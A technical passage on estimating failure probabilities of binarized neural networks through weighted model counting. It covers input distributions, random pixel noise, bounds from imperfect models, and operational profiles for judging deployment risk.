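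Only one row of each table applies to any given input, so the rows can share random bits, as DeWeight's two chains do. Suppose each of 100 pixels depends on the pixels to its left and above it, so that its table has four rows, and each row's probability takes seven random bits. The encoding would need 2,800 random bits if every row had its own, but only 700 if the rows of each table shared them, the same number as for independent pixels.

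Entries of 0 are easier to handle, because an ordinary clause can exclude that combination of values. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* notes that encodings that exploit such regularities can be critical for efficient counting.

### A Bayesian network fitted to census data

Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to US census data from 2018 for their benchmark MiniACSIncome. The data cover 102,621 people and eight variables: sex, class of work, education, weekly working hours, marital status, race, relationship within the household, and age.

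They started with the variables that have no parents and worked through the network. For each combination of parent values, they selected the matching people and copied the next variable's frequencies among them. To get the distribution of education, for example, they looked at people of one sex and one race at a time. Where age was a parent, as for marital status, they used three age groups (17–34, 35–59 and 60–95) instead of 78 separate ages. For age itself, they fitted a mixture of four normal distributions with limited ranges and converted it to whole years.

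They then drew 10,000 artificial people from the network. The distributions of the individual variables and the correlations between them matched those in the data reasonably well.

Their bounding algorithm took 219 seconds with four variables and 1,314 seconds with seven. It did not finish within an hour with all eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations. A compact binary code for the eight variables would need about 35 bits, roughly half as many as NPAQ's census records use. The benchmark would therefore be a good test of weighted counting on a binarized network.

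The team warns against fitting the input model to the network's training data, but they trained the benchmark's classifiers on 56 percent of the records they used to fit the input model. This does not matter in a test of speed, but it could hide errors in a real audit. If the records leave out a group of people, the classifier learns nothing about that group and the input model gives the group little or no weight, so the verification would miss the classifier's errors on them.

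### A generator in front of the classifier

An analyst can also write a distribution as a generator, a circuit that turns fair random bits into an input. The formula then describes the generator, the classifier that receives its output, and the condition that counts as a violation. The probability of a violation is the fraction of random-bit settings that lead to one.

*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* gives an example with three random bits, which form a number from 0 to 7. The first output bit is 1 only if the number is 3, and the second is 1 only if the number is greater than 3.

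| Output | Random numbers that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 1, 2 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 01 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4/8 |
| 11 | none | 0 |

At least one output bit is 1 in five of the eight settings, so this event has probability 5/8. Only two distinct outputs qualify, 10 and 01, and counting each once would ignore that 01 is four times as likely as 10. The sampling set must therefore contain the random bits. It no longer needs the input bits, because the random bits determine them.

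A generator's random bits can make the sampling set much larger. If the generator uses seven random bits for each of 100 pixels, the sampling set grows from 100 variables to 700. Each parity constraint involves about half of the sampling set, so its average length rises from 50 variables to 350.

A generator can represent any distribution over a finite set if the probabilities are fractions. In the two-bit example, four random bits form a number from 0 to 15, and the formula excludes the numbers from 10 to 15. The generator outputs 11 if the number is 0 and 00 if it is from 1 to 9. One of the ten allowed settings produces a violation, which gives the correct probability of 0.1.

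The same method could use 16 random bits to pick one of the 48,842 Adult records. But the result would be the network's failure rate on those records, which is much easier to find by running the network on all of them. A generator is useful only if it also produces realistic inputs that are missing from the data.

Neural networks can learn to encode a distribution from data. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) connected image generators to digit classifiers and measured how often each classifier recognized the digit that the generator was supposed to draw. The generators were generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generators took random real numbers as input, and Fijalkow and Gupta estimated the probabilities by sampling. They trained one set of generators on the original MNIST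 images and another on a larger set that included rotated, sheared and shifted copies.

| Classifier | Generators trained on original images | Generators trained on altered images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on original images | 98.89% | 92.82% | 99.79% |
| Large, trained on altered images | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
| Trained by defensive distillation | 99.64% | 94.78% | 99.17% |

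All the classifiers scored above 99 percent on test images, but their scores differed more with the generators. The ranking also depended on which set of generators was used. The distilled network scored highest with the first set, and the large network trained on altered images scored highest with the second.

Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit per half. The two gave very similar results, so Fijalkow and Gupta concluded that the choice of generator matters little if it is good and well trained. This seems too optimistic, because the two generators had the same design and similar data and so could share the same errors. In the table, changing the training data also lowered one classifier's score by six percentage points.

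Some of the classifier's apparent errors may also be due to bad images from the generator. When five people looked at 100 generated images, four of the images were either unrecognizable or identified as the wrong digit.

To use a generator like this in a count, an analyst would have to replace it with a binarized version and add all of its neurons to the formula. Fijalkow and Gupta's generators had layers of 256, 512, 1,024 and 784 neurons. The weights between those layers alone total about 1.46 million, roughly 28 times the number of parameters in NPAQ's largest test network. A generator for 10×10 images could be smaller, but might still be larger than the network under test.

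### Restricting inputs to a plausible region

Another option is to use data only to decide which inputs are plausible, then weight those inputs equally. The formula includes the restriction to plausible inputs as an extra condition.

Counting only plausible inputs excludes noise but does not give the remaining inputs realistic weights. In the two-bit example, the plausible inputs are 00 and 11, so the computed probability of a violation is 0.5. The true value is 0.1, so this estimate is worse than the 0.25 from an unrestricted count.

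A similar problem occurs with images. Suppose a formula allows only 10×10 images with at most 26 dark pixels, a reasonable upper limit for a digit. There are far more ways to place 26 dark pixels than 13, and about two-thirds of the allowed images have exactly 26. Equal weighting therefore puts most of the weight on images at the edge of the plausible region.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a learned model to choose a region with a known probability. The model is a flow, a neural network that converts random noise into images and can run backwards to find the noise that would produce an image. Running it backwards lets one compute how densely the model's images are concentrated around any image.

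The flow consists mainly of layers that leave some values unchanged and add a function of them to the others. Such layers preserve volume, so the densest region of noise maps onto the densest region of images. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of its components. To select the densest images with total probability q, a verifier therefore only has to limit this sum to a value computed directly from the noise distribution.

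Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow for each digit on 10×10 MNIST images and placed it in front of a classifier. They asked a solver for images that the classifier labelled as 7 or 8 with low confidence. Without the flow, the solver returned noise. When they restricted the search to the densest 1 percent of the flow's distribution, it returned images that resembled the digits. A restriction based on an autoencoder can produce similar images, but it does not let the analyst choose the region's probability.

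They also tested the speed of two verifiers, Marabou and ERAN. For classifiers with up to 15 layers, both took seconds to prove that every image in part of the densest region for the digit 0 received the correct label. Marabou slowed down as that part grew, and reached the 200-second time limit at a size that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

These results show whether a region contains failures, but they don't give the probability of failure. If a region has probability q under the model and contains no failures, the total probability of failure is at most 1 − q. For the densest 1 percent, that limit is 99 percent, which is useless as an estimate of the failure rate. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would require a proof for the densest 99 percent, which includes many unusual images.

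### Mixed discrete and continuous inputs

Weighted model integration extends weighted counting to inputs that combine bits with real numbers. A program divides the possible inputs into regions where each logical condition and inequality has a fixed truth value. It then integrates a weight function over each region and adds up the results.

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, give an example with a bit A and two real numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1. If A is true, x + y must be at most 1. The weight function takes a different form in each region:

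| Region | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| A true, x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| A false, x + y ≤ 1 | xy | 1/24 |
| A false, x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

The total is 13/24, so the probability that A is true is (1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13. If there are no continuous variables, each integral reduces to a single weight, and the method becomes ordinary weighted counting.

The weights can come from several kinds of learned model. A density estimation tree divides the data into boxes with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each box a constant density. It enters the formula as nested "if-then-else" conditions. Sum-product networks extend mixtures by both averaging and multiplying simple distributions of single variables.

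Morettin and colleagues tested the method on synthetic income data. A network with two hidden layers of eight neurons used a person's weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage to predict whether their yearly income exceeded $35,000. The team fitted one density tree to the data for women and another to the data for men, then combined the trees to measure fairness and robustness exactly. In a version of the data where women had lower wages, the network became less fair as its accuracy improved.

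They also found that a network trained on data without the wage gap had about a 20 percent chance of violating the rule that a higher wage should not lower the predicted income. They used a uniform distribution for this test instead of the density trees, so the 20 percent is not an estimate of how often the rule fails for people like those in the data.

The main obstacle is scale. Exact weighted model integration is at least as hard as model counting, and this experiment used only three inputs and 16 hidden neurons. Researchers are working on approximations, but the method is not yet an option for images with many pixels.

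### How much can an imperfect model change the result?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Because V is one such set, the true and computed probabilities of a violation cannot differ by more than this distance. For distributions P and Q over a finite set, the distance is

½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x.

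The table applies this to the two-bit example, with one frequency per bit as the fitted model.

| Input | True probability | Fitted probability | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 11 (the violating set) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The distance is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18, while the probabilities of a violation differ by only 0.09. A different network that failed whenever the bits agreed would reach the limit of 0.18, because the true probability would be 1 and the computed one 0.82.

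The bound is not very useful for rare failures. Here, the computed probability is 0.01, but the true value could be anywhere between 0 and 0.19. If a count gives a probability of one in a million and the distance is 0.01, the true probability could be about 1 percent. A smaller ε would not narrow this range.

A bound on the ratio between each input's true probability and its probability in the model can be more informative. If no input is more than c times as likely in reality as in the model, the true probability of a violation is at most c times the computed one. In the two-bit example, c is 10 because the input 11 is 10 times as likely in reality as in the model. The bound is therefore 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which equals the true probability.

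In practice, nobody knows the true distribution, so an analyst cannot calculate either bound directly. But data can show that a model is poor. If some event has a probability of 0.05 in the model but almost never happens in a large set of new data, the total variation distance must be close to 0.05 or more. For example, an analyst could check how often a model of the census data produces records of female husbands.

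A model can pass a few such checks even when the distance is large. Suppose two bits are fair and independent, and a third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Each bit is 1 half of the time and no two are correlated, so a uniform model matches every individual frequency and pairwise correlation, but its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.5. If a network fails on exactly the four inputs with an odd number of 1s, the model gives a failure probability of 0.5, but the true probability is 0. So comparing frequencies and correlations for MiniACSIncome does not show how accurate its violation probabilities are.

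### Combinations never seen in the data

The 102,621 people in MiniACSIncome can cover at most about 0.004 percent of the 2.4 billion possible combinations of input values, so the model's structure determines the probability of almost all of them. A Bayesian network can give a new combination a positive probability if each of its values appears in the data together with its parent values. But if no one with certain parent values belongs to some category, copying the frequencies gives that category a probability of zero for those parent values, and any failures there are left out of the count.

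A combination may be missing from the data because it is impossible or because it is rare. An analyst can exclude impossible combinations with explicit conditions in the formula. For rare ones, analysts usually use smoothing, which moves some probability to combinations that the data do not contain.

A simple form of smoothing adds one imaginary person to each category. Suppose a table row is based on 20 people in five categories, with 16 in the largest and none in the smallest. Smoothing raises the smallest category's probability from 0 to 1/25 = 0.04 and lowers the largest one's from 0.8 to 17/25 = 0.68. The choice of smoothing has a large effect here because the row is based on so few people, but it would hardly matter with thousands.

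The data also give some indication of the total probability of the unseen combinations. Under the Good–Turing estimate, it is roughly the share of records whose combination appears only once. If 30 percent of the records are unique, about 30 percent of new people should have combinations that are not in the data.

An analyst could also smooth a whole distribution by mixing it with the uniform one. If the uniform part has a weight of 1 percent, the result is 0.99 times the fitted model's probability of a violation plus 0.01 times the violation fraction. Every input then has a nonzero probability, but failures on noise affect the result again. The network in the earlier example never fails on normal digits but has a violation fraction of 0.96. Even if the fitted model correctly gives a failure probability of 0, smoothing would raise the result to 0.0096.

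Mixing in the model with one frequency per pixel would be better than mixing in the uniform distribution. Both give every image a positive probability, as long as no pixel has a frequency of exactly 0 or 1 in the per-pixel model, but most images drawn from the per-pixel model have a realistic amount of ink. Both components of the mixture use literal weights, so a counter can process them separately, and the analyst can report how much of the final probability comes from smoothing.

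## How can random perturbations be encoded as weights?

It takes a lot of data to learn how likely every possible digit or census record is. An analyst needs much less if they start from a real input and model only what might happen to it before it reaches the network, such as electrical noise in a camera. This perturbation model gives the possible altered versions of the input and the probability of each. If the noise affects all pixels alike, the analyst can compute the probability of failure from plain counts, without a weighted counter.

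### Equal weights favour the most damaged images

NPAQ's robustness query counts how many images within k flipped pixels of a given image the network misclassifies. The number of pixels in which two images differ is their Hamming distance, or simply their distance, and the images within distance k of the original form a ball around it. Baluta and colleagues ran the query on four networks, using 30 randomly chosen test images and values of k from 2 to 5. The table shows the averages for the first network, which has one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

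| Flipped pixels | Possible images | Misclassified images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 5,051 | 561 | 11.10% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 26,631 | 16.47% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 685,415 | 17.48% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 16,765,457 | 22.27% |

The paper's formula for the query allows up to k flips, but the published shares for k = 3, 4 and 5 are computed over only the images with exactly k flips.

Suppose an analyst pools these results and treats every image within five flips as equally likely. The ball contains about 79.4 million images. About 95 percent of them have exactly five flips, and only one in about 790,000 has fewer than two. The pooled failure share is 22.0 percent, almost the same as the share for five flips alone. With a limit of six flips, about 94 percent of the images would have exactly six. The pooled share therefore depends mostly on the analyst's choice of the limit k, and hardly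 at all on lightly damaged images.

The paper concludes that the first network has fewer misclassified images than the other three, but its table shows that the third network has fewer than the first at every setting except five flips. For the largest network, the average share of misclassified images rises from 21.17 percent at four flips to 38.70 percent at five. Four of the 30 queries ran out of time at four flips, compared with 17 at five flips, so the two averages cover different images.

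### Independent pixel noise

Camera noise usually changes a few pixels and rarely changes many. The simplest model flips each of the n pixels independently with probability r, the flip rate. An image at distance d from the original has d flipped pixels and n − d unchanged ones, so its weight is

rᵈ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

With 100 pixels and r = 0.01, an average of one pixel flips. The table compares this noise with equal weights inside the ball.

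| Flipped pixels | Probability with equal weights | Probability at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 0.006% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 0.3% |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0.05% |

A network that outputs the last bit of its input fails whenever that bit flips, so its failure probability under the noise is exactly r, or 1 percent. If all images in the ball have equal weight, however, the network fails on 4.9 percent of them, because most have five flips and each flip has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the last bit.

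This network comes from *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), which compares random flips with the most damaging ones. In the random, untrained networks it studies, the average number of random flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n, while the distance to the nearest input with a different class grows only like √(n/ln n). Going from 100 to 10,000 pixels would multiply the number of random flips by 100 but the distance by only about 7. A network can therefore withstand random noise well and still have nearby failures that an attacker could find. The paper presents the last-bit network as a reminder that trained networks may behave differently.

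### One plain count per distance

All images at the same distance have the same weight, so a program can count them without weights and multiply once at the end. Let A(d) be the number of misclassified images at distance exactly d. The probability of failure is then

A(0) × (1 − r)ⁿ + A(1) × r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + A(n) × rⁿ.

The counts do not depend on the flip rate r, so one set of counts gives the probability of failure for every r. At r = 0.5, every image has weight 1/2ⁿ, and the formula gives the ordinary violation fraction.

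To restrict a query to distance d, the formula uses the literal for each pixel that is true if the pixel has flipped, and requires exactly d of these literals to be true. The same kind of condition on a sum of bits describes a neuron.

Applying the formula to NPAQ's first network at r = 0.01 gives these contributions:

| Flipped pixels | Misclassified images | Weight of each image | Contribution |
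|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26,631 | 3.77 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00% |
| 4 | 685,415 | 3.81 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.26% |
| 5 | 16,765,457 | 3.85 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.06% |

Together they add 1.3 percentage points. Images with six or more flips can add at most 0.05 points, even if the network misclassifies all of them.

The main uncertainty comes from the 561 misclassified images with up to two flips. Assuming the network classifies the original correctly, these images contribute 2.1 percent to the probability of failure if they all have two flips, and 38.7 percent if they include all 100 images with a single flip. The total probability of failure could therefore be anywhere from about 3.4 to 40 percent. A smaller ε would not narrow this range, because NPAQ counted distances 1 and 2 together. Separating them would have taken little computation, since the network could be run on each of the 5,050 images with one or two flips.

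If five of the 561 images had a single flip and the rest had two, the probability of failure would be about 0.5 percent at r = 0.001 and 5.3 percent at r = 0.01. At r = 0.02 it would be between 9.8 and 11.3 percent, because images with six or more flips would then matter more.

Baluta and colleagues also used the pooled count for up to two flips to test two defences. Both retrain a network on images that an attack has altered by up to two pixels. One generates these images in advance, and the other during retraining. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network misclassified more altered images than the original did. Baluta and colleagues take this as support for an earlier suggestion that plain binarized networks are more robust than retrained ones.

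But 98 percent of the images in these counts have two flips, and at r = 0.01 an image with one flip is 99 times as likely as an image with two. For the third architecture, the first defence reduced the average count from 518 to 431 after five epochs. Despite the lower count, the retrained network would be more likely than the original to fail under this noise if it had one more single-flip failure per test image.

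### Images that are wrong before any pixel flips

At r = 0.01, there is a 36.6 percent chance that no pixel flips, so an original image that the network misclassifies adds 36.6 percentage points to its own failure probability. This matters for NPAQ's first network, which had a test accuracy of 76 percent. Zhang and colleagues, who built the exact tool BDD4BNN, tested four networks on ten images each, and the network misclassified the original in 14 of the 40 cases. An analyst should report A(0) separately, since noise does not cause these errors.

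BDD4BNN can also supply the separate counts. To find the largest safe distance around an image, it extends the ball by one distance at a time and examines only the new images. Its published totals are for whole balls, but subtracting each total from the next gives the count at a single distance. For a network with the same layout as NPAQ's first one, the average number of misclassified images is 1,806 within two flips, 65,054 within three and 1,501,691 within four. This leaves 63,248 at exactly three flips and 1,436,637 at exactly four, or 39.1 and 36.6 percent of the images at those distances. The share can fall with distance, partly because flipping pixels can correct an image the network had misclassified.

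These exact counts take much more time and memory at larger distances. For this network, building the diagrams took an average of 0.65 seconds for two flips, 23 seconds for three and 11 minutes for four. At six flips, BDD4BNN ran out of memory on all ten images.

### How many distances are enough?

For a 100-pixel image with r = 0.01, the original and distances of one to five flips cover all but 0.05 percent of the probability. With r = 0.05, they leave out 38 percent, and reducing the remainder to below 0.05 percent requires distances up to 13 flips. Larger images also need more distances. With 784 pixels and r = 0.01, about 79 percent of the probability lies beyond five flips.

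Stopping early gives a range, because the remaining images could all be failures or all be correct. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also compute a guaranteed range, for networks with randomly disturbed inputs. They search for safe and unsafe regions of the input space and keep refining them to narrow the range.

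If the counts are (ε, δ) estimates, the guarantee also applies to the probability, as it does for a mixture model. When counts are estimated at five distances, a δ of 0.04 for each gives an overall δ of 0.2 for all flip rates at once.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that the errors can be large in practice. They compared 115 of NPAQ's estimates with their own exact counts, and 26 were outside the allowed factor of 1.8. With δ = 0.2, the guarantee allows for about 23 misses, so 26 could be due to chance. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that estimates are always much better than guaranteed.

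Grouping by distance is the easiest case of the weight bands that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, because the tilt in each band is exactly 1. WeightMC would perform poorly on the whole ball because, at r = 0.01, the original is 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, times as likely as an image with five flips.

### Literal weights and unequal flip rates

Literal weights can express the same noise. If a pixel is dark in the original, its bit gets a weight of 0.99 for dark and 0.01 for light. If the pixel is light, the weights are reversed. With DeWeight's chain formulas, however, a flip rate of 1/100 takes seven new bits per pixel, or 700 for a 100-pixel image. The analyst would also have to repeat the whole count for every flip rate.

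But literal weights allow each pixel to have its own rate, which is useful if some parts of a sensor are noisier than others. The distance method works only if there are few distinct rates. With two rates, a program has to count images separately for each combination of the numbers of flips in the two groups of pixels.

A common reason to use two flip rates is to preserve the average amount of ink. If a digit has 13 dark pixels and 87 light ones, flipping all pixels at the same rate adds more dark pixels than it removes on average. To offset the removal of 5 percent of the dark pixels, an analyst would darken about 0.75 percent of the light ones. The weight of an image then depends on how many pixels turned dark and how many turned light. With up to five flips in total, there are 21 combinations of these two counts, including no flips.

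Randomized smoothing, a technique that combines a classifier's answers for many noisy copies of an input, uses this kind of noise on binary data. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) points out that computing the combined answer exactly becomes intractable as the input grows. For a related calculation, which compares the noise around two inputs, *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) groups binary strings by the number of flips among the bits where the inputs differ. If they differ in m bits, there are only m + 1 groups, however long the inputs are. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) notes that the computation this method needs grows exponentially with the number of distinct flip rates, and uses a different calculation when rates vary across the input.

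### When the noise distribution is unknown

An analyst often has to guess the noise distribution, and the guess can change the result considerably. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often four kinds of noise changed the answers of real-valued image classifiers. The tests used only images the classifier had labelled correctly and limited every kind of noise to the same maximum change per pixel. For one classifier of small colour photographs, the failure rate was 2.8 percent with uniform noise, 4.7 percent with Gaussian noise and 4.9 percent with Laplace noise.

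Wang and colleagues learned the fourth distribution by training a model to produce noise that made the classifier fail as often as possible, which raised the failure rate to 23.7 percent. They present this as a conservative estimate for cases where nobody knows the real noise.

It is more cautious than the other three, but it is not necessarily the worst case. In theory, noise that can adapt to the input should be at least as harmful as noise that cannot. In one experiment, though, adaptive noise caused failures on 15.8 percent of images and non-adaptive noise on 26.8 percent, so training had not produced the most harmful adaptive noise.

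Independent bit flips make a cautious estimate much easier. Once a program has counted A(d) for every relevant distance, the analyst can evaluate the formula at many flip rates in a plausible range and report the highest result. The same counts also limit the failure probability under any noise that makes all images at the same distance equally likely. That probability is a weighted average of the share of images that fail at each distance, so it cannot exceed the largest share.

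### Damage to neighbouring pixels

Dirt, glare and faulty sensors tend to affect neighbouring pixels together. Suppose a fault inverts a 3×3 block in one out of every nine 10×10 images. On average, one pixel flips per image, as it does under independent noise with r = 0.01. But the fault flips nine pixels together in 11 percent of images, while independent noise flips nine or more in fewer than one image in a million. The limit based on distance no longer applies, because a network might misclassify few of the images with nine flipped pixels but all of those in which the pixels form a block.

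Random bits that many pixels share can encode this kind of damage. The block has 8 × 8 = 64 possible positions, so six random bits can select one. Four more bits form a number that the formula restricts to the values 0 to 8, and the block appears if the number is 0. Each pixel differs from the original exactly when the block appears and covers it. There are 64 × 9 = 576 allowed settings of the random bits, and the probability of failure is the number of failing settings divided by 576.

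This example is small enough to solve by running the network on the original and the 64 damaged images. A counter becomes useful when independent noise is added to the block, because the number of possible images is then enormous. An analyst could add 700 random bits for the pixel noise, or count by distance around each of the 65 images and take a weighted average of the results, with a weight of 8/9 for the original and 1/576 for each damaged image.

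If dirt turns the block white instead of inverting it, several positions may leave the image unchanged because the pixels there were already white. The sampling set therefore has to include the random bits, as it does with a generator.

### Noise around many data points

A probability computed for one image applies only to that image. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a person's voice. Varying two of one patient's measurements gave a region of 1,089 possible inputs, of which the first network misclassified 12 and the second 273. Averaged over 11 such regions, however, the second network classified 95.4 percent of inputs correctly, compared with 90.4 percent for the first. All inputs within a region had equal weight, so the reversal came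 entirely from the choice of starting points.

Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that robustness should be judged against the distribution of real inputs, which data can approximate. They suggest that a network might reasonably count as robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs.

A simple way to encode random perturbations as weights is to average over data points. The analyst picks a data point at random and flips its bits at rate r. This smooths the data distribution by spreading each data point's probability over the inputs around it. The overall failure probability is the average of the failure probabilities around the individual points, so a program can compute each of these from that point's distance counts, without a formula for the whole distribution. For digits, each altered image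 keeps the correct class of its original.

In the two-bit example, where 90 percent of real inputs are 00, 10 percent are 11 and the network fails only on 11, a flip rate of 0.1 gives

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

This is close to the true value of 0.1. But the smoothed distribution also gives the inputs 01 and 10 a combined probability of 0.18, although neither ever occurs.

The computing time depends on the number of test points. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so counting at four flips and at five flips around each would take 20,000 queries, with smaller distances covered by running the network directly. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that imply its fastest counter averaged about three minutes for each NPAQ robustness query it solved. At that speed, 20,000 queries would take about six weeks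 on one processor core. The real time would probably be longer, because most queries in that benchmark allow only two flips. Using a random sample of test images would take less time but add a sampling error that ε and δ do not cover.

The flip rate also limits how far the result extends beyond the data. At r = 0.01, a typical altered image differs from a test image by about one pixel, while a digit in someone else's handwriting may differ by dozens. A higher rate changes more pixels, but it adds random speckle that doesn't resemble the differences between people's handwriting.

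## What does a violation fraction say about risk in deployment?

Suppose a program finds that a network violates its requirement on one in a million of the allowed inputs. It is tempting to conclude that the network will fail about once in every million uses. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The formula describes the network in use, and the property matches what its users would call a failure.
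2. The allowed inputs include everything the network will receive.
3. The deployment distribution P gives the violating set V about the same probability as the uniform distribution does.
4. Each use is a new, independent draw from P, and P does not change.

Proofs about the encoding support part of premise 1, and an engineer can check premise 2 against the input format. The count provides no support for premise 3. If the violation fraction u is strictly between 0 and 1, at least one input violates the property and at least one does not. A distribution that always produces a violating input has a failure probability of 1, and one that always produces a non-violating input has a failure probability of 0. Mixing these distributions can give any value in between, so u alone is compatible with any failure rate. NPAQ's trojan experiments show large errors in both directions on trained networks.

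### Bounds that need an assumption about P

One way to limit the failure probability is to limit how likely any single input can be. No member of V can contribute more than the probability of the most likely input, so

P(V) ≤ (size of V) × (largest probability of any single input).

With 100 input bits and a violation fraction u of one in a million, V has about 1.3 × 10²⁴ members, or roughly 2⁸⁰, so the bound is below 1 only if every input has a probability below about 2⁻⁸⁰. If no input has a probability above 2⁻⁹⁰, the bound is about 0.1 percent, which is useful but still a thousand times the violation fraction.

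Real inputs are much more concentrated. In the earlier model of digits, each of 100 pixels is independently dark with probability 0.13. The most likely image is blank, with probability 0.87¹⁰⁰, or about 9 in 10 million. The bound is then about 10¹⁸, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A network that failed on exactly the images with at most 26 dark pixels would have a violation fraction below one in a million. Its failure rate would still be close to 1 in this case, because more than 99.9 percent of the images that this model produces have at most 26 dark pixels.

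A second bound uses the entropy H of P, which measures how spread out P is. H is the average of log₂(1/P(x)) over inputs x drawn from P. It is n bits for a uniform distribution over n-bit inputs and 0 if the same input always occurs.

The bound comes from splitting the entropy into two parts. Whether an input lies in V accounts for at most 1 bit. The rest depends on which input it is. Inside V there are 2ⁿ × u possibilities, which allow at most n − log₂(1/u) bits, and outside V there are at most n bits. Therefore

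H ≤ 1 + P(V) × (n − log₂(1/u)) + (1 − P(V)) × n,

which rearranges to

P(V) ≤ (n − H + 1) / log₂(1/u).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) gives a version of this inequality for any two distributions. Here, one of them is uniform.

The bound is also vacuous for handwritten digits. *PixelVAE* (2016) reports that its best model of black-and-white MNIST images uses an average of about 79 nats, or 114 bits, to describe a test image. Apart from sampling error, no model can use fewer bits on average than the true entropy, so H is probably at most about 114 bits for these 784-pixel images. With H = 114 and u equal to one in a million, the bound is (784 − 114 + 1)/19.9, or about 34. It would fall below 1 only if u were under about 10⁻²⁰².

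The bound is informative for 100-bit inputs with an entropy of 98 bits and the same u, where it equals (100 − 98 + 1)/19.9, or about 15 percent. The actual worst case is not much lower, since a distribution that spreads 12.8 percent of its probability evenly over V and the rest evenly over the other inputs has an entropy of 98 bits. A network with a violation fraction of one in a million can therefore have a failure rate of about one in eight when the entropy is only two bits below its maximum of 100.

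### A count of zero

If the count is proved to be zero, V is empty, so the probability of a violation is zero under every distribution on the inputs covered. This holds without an estimate of P or any assumption about how the bits depend on each other. If a satisfiability solver has proved that the formula has no solutions, the result doesn't depend on the (ε, δ) guarantee either. A proved count of zero is the only result that carries over to deployment without assumptions, and it doesn't require counting because an ordinary yes-or-no verifier provides the same guarantee.

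A violation fraction of zero over only some of the inputs can also be useful, because the failure probability is then at most the probability that an input falls outside that region. Suppose a solver proves that a network classifies a 100-pixel image correctly after any change of up to five pixels. If each pixel flips independently with probability 0.01, the failure probability around that image is at most 0.05 percent. If the damage affects neighbouring pixels together, the proof still holds, but the analyst must recalculate how often more than five pixels change.

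### Operational profiles

Software reliability engineers have long faced the same gap between faults and failures. They call the distribution of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines the probability of failure on a single use as the total probability of the failing inputs under this profile. For a deterministic network and a clear definition of failure, this probability equals the weighted count of V.

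Zhao uses an old study of nine large IBM products to show why the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A violation fraction has the same weakness, because it counts every failing input regardless of how often that input occurs in deployment.

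Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, combine an operational profile with local robustness estimates. Their result is the probability of misclassification per input. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells. The cells must be smaller than the distance that separates examples of different classes, so that each cell has one correct label.
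2. Estimate the probability of each cell from data, using a method that spreads some probability around every data point.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and measure how often the network misclassifies them.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the results.

For a binarized network, a counter could replace the sampling in step 3.

Zhao and colleagues compared this weighted sum with the plain average of the cells' failure rates. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the two are equal when the profile is flat, so the plain average serves as a uniform count.

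| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 colour photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.6 in the main example, where misclassifications cluster near the boundary between the classes, as do most of the data. It cut the rate by a factor of 2.9 for MNIST and hardly changed it for the photographs, where the estimated profile was fairly flat.

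The gaps are modest compared with those in the trojan experiments. One reason may be that the image tests covered only the most probable cells (170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10) in a compressed representation that a neural network learned from the data. Even the plain average therefore excluded most of the noise that dominates a count over the whole hypercube.

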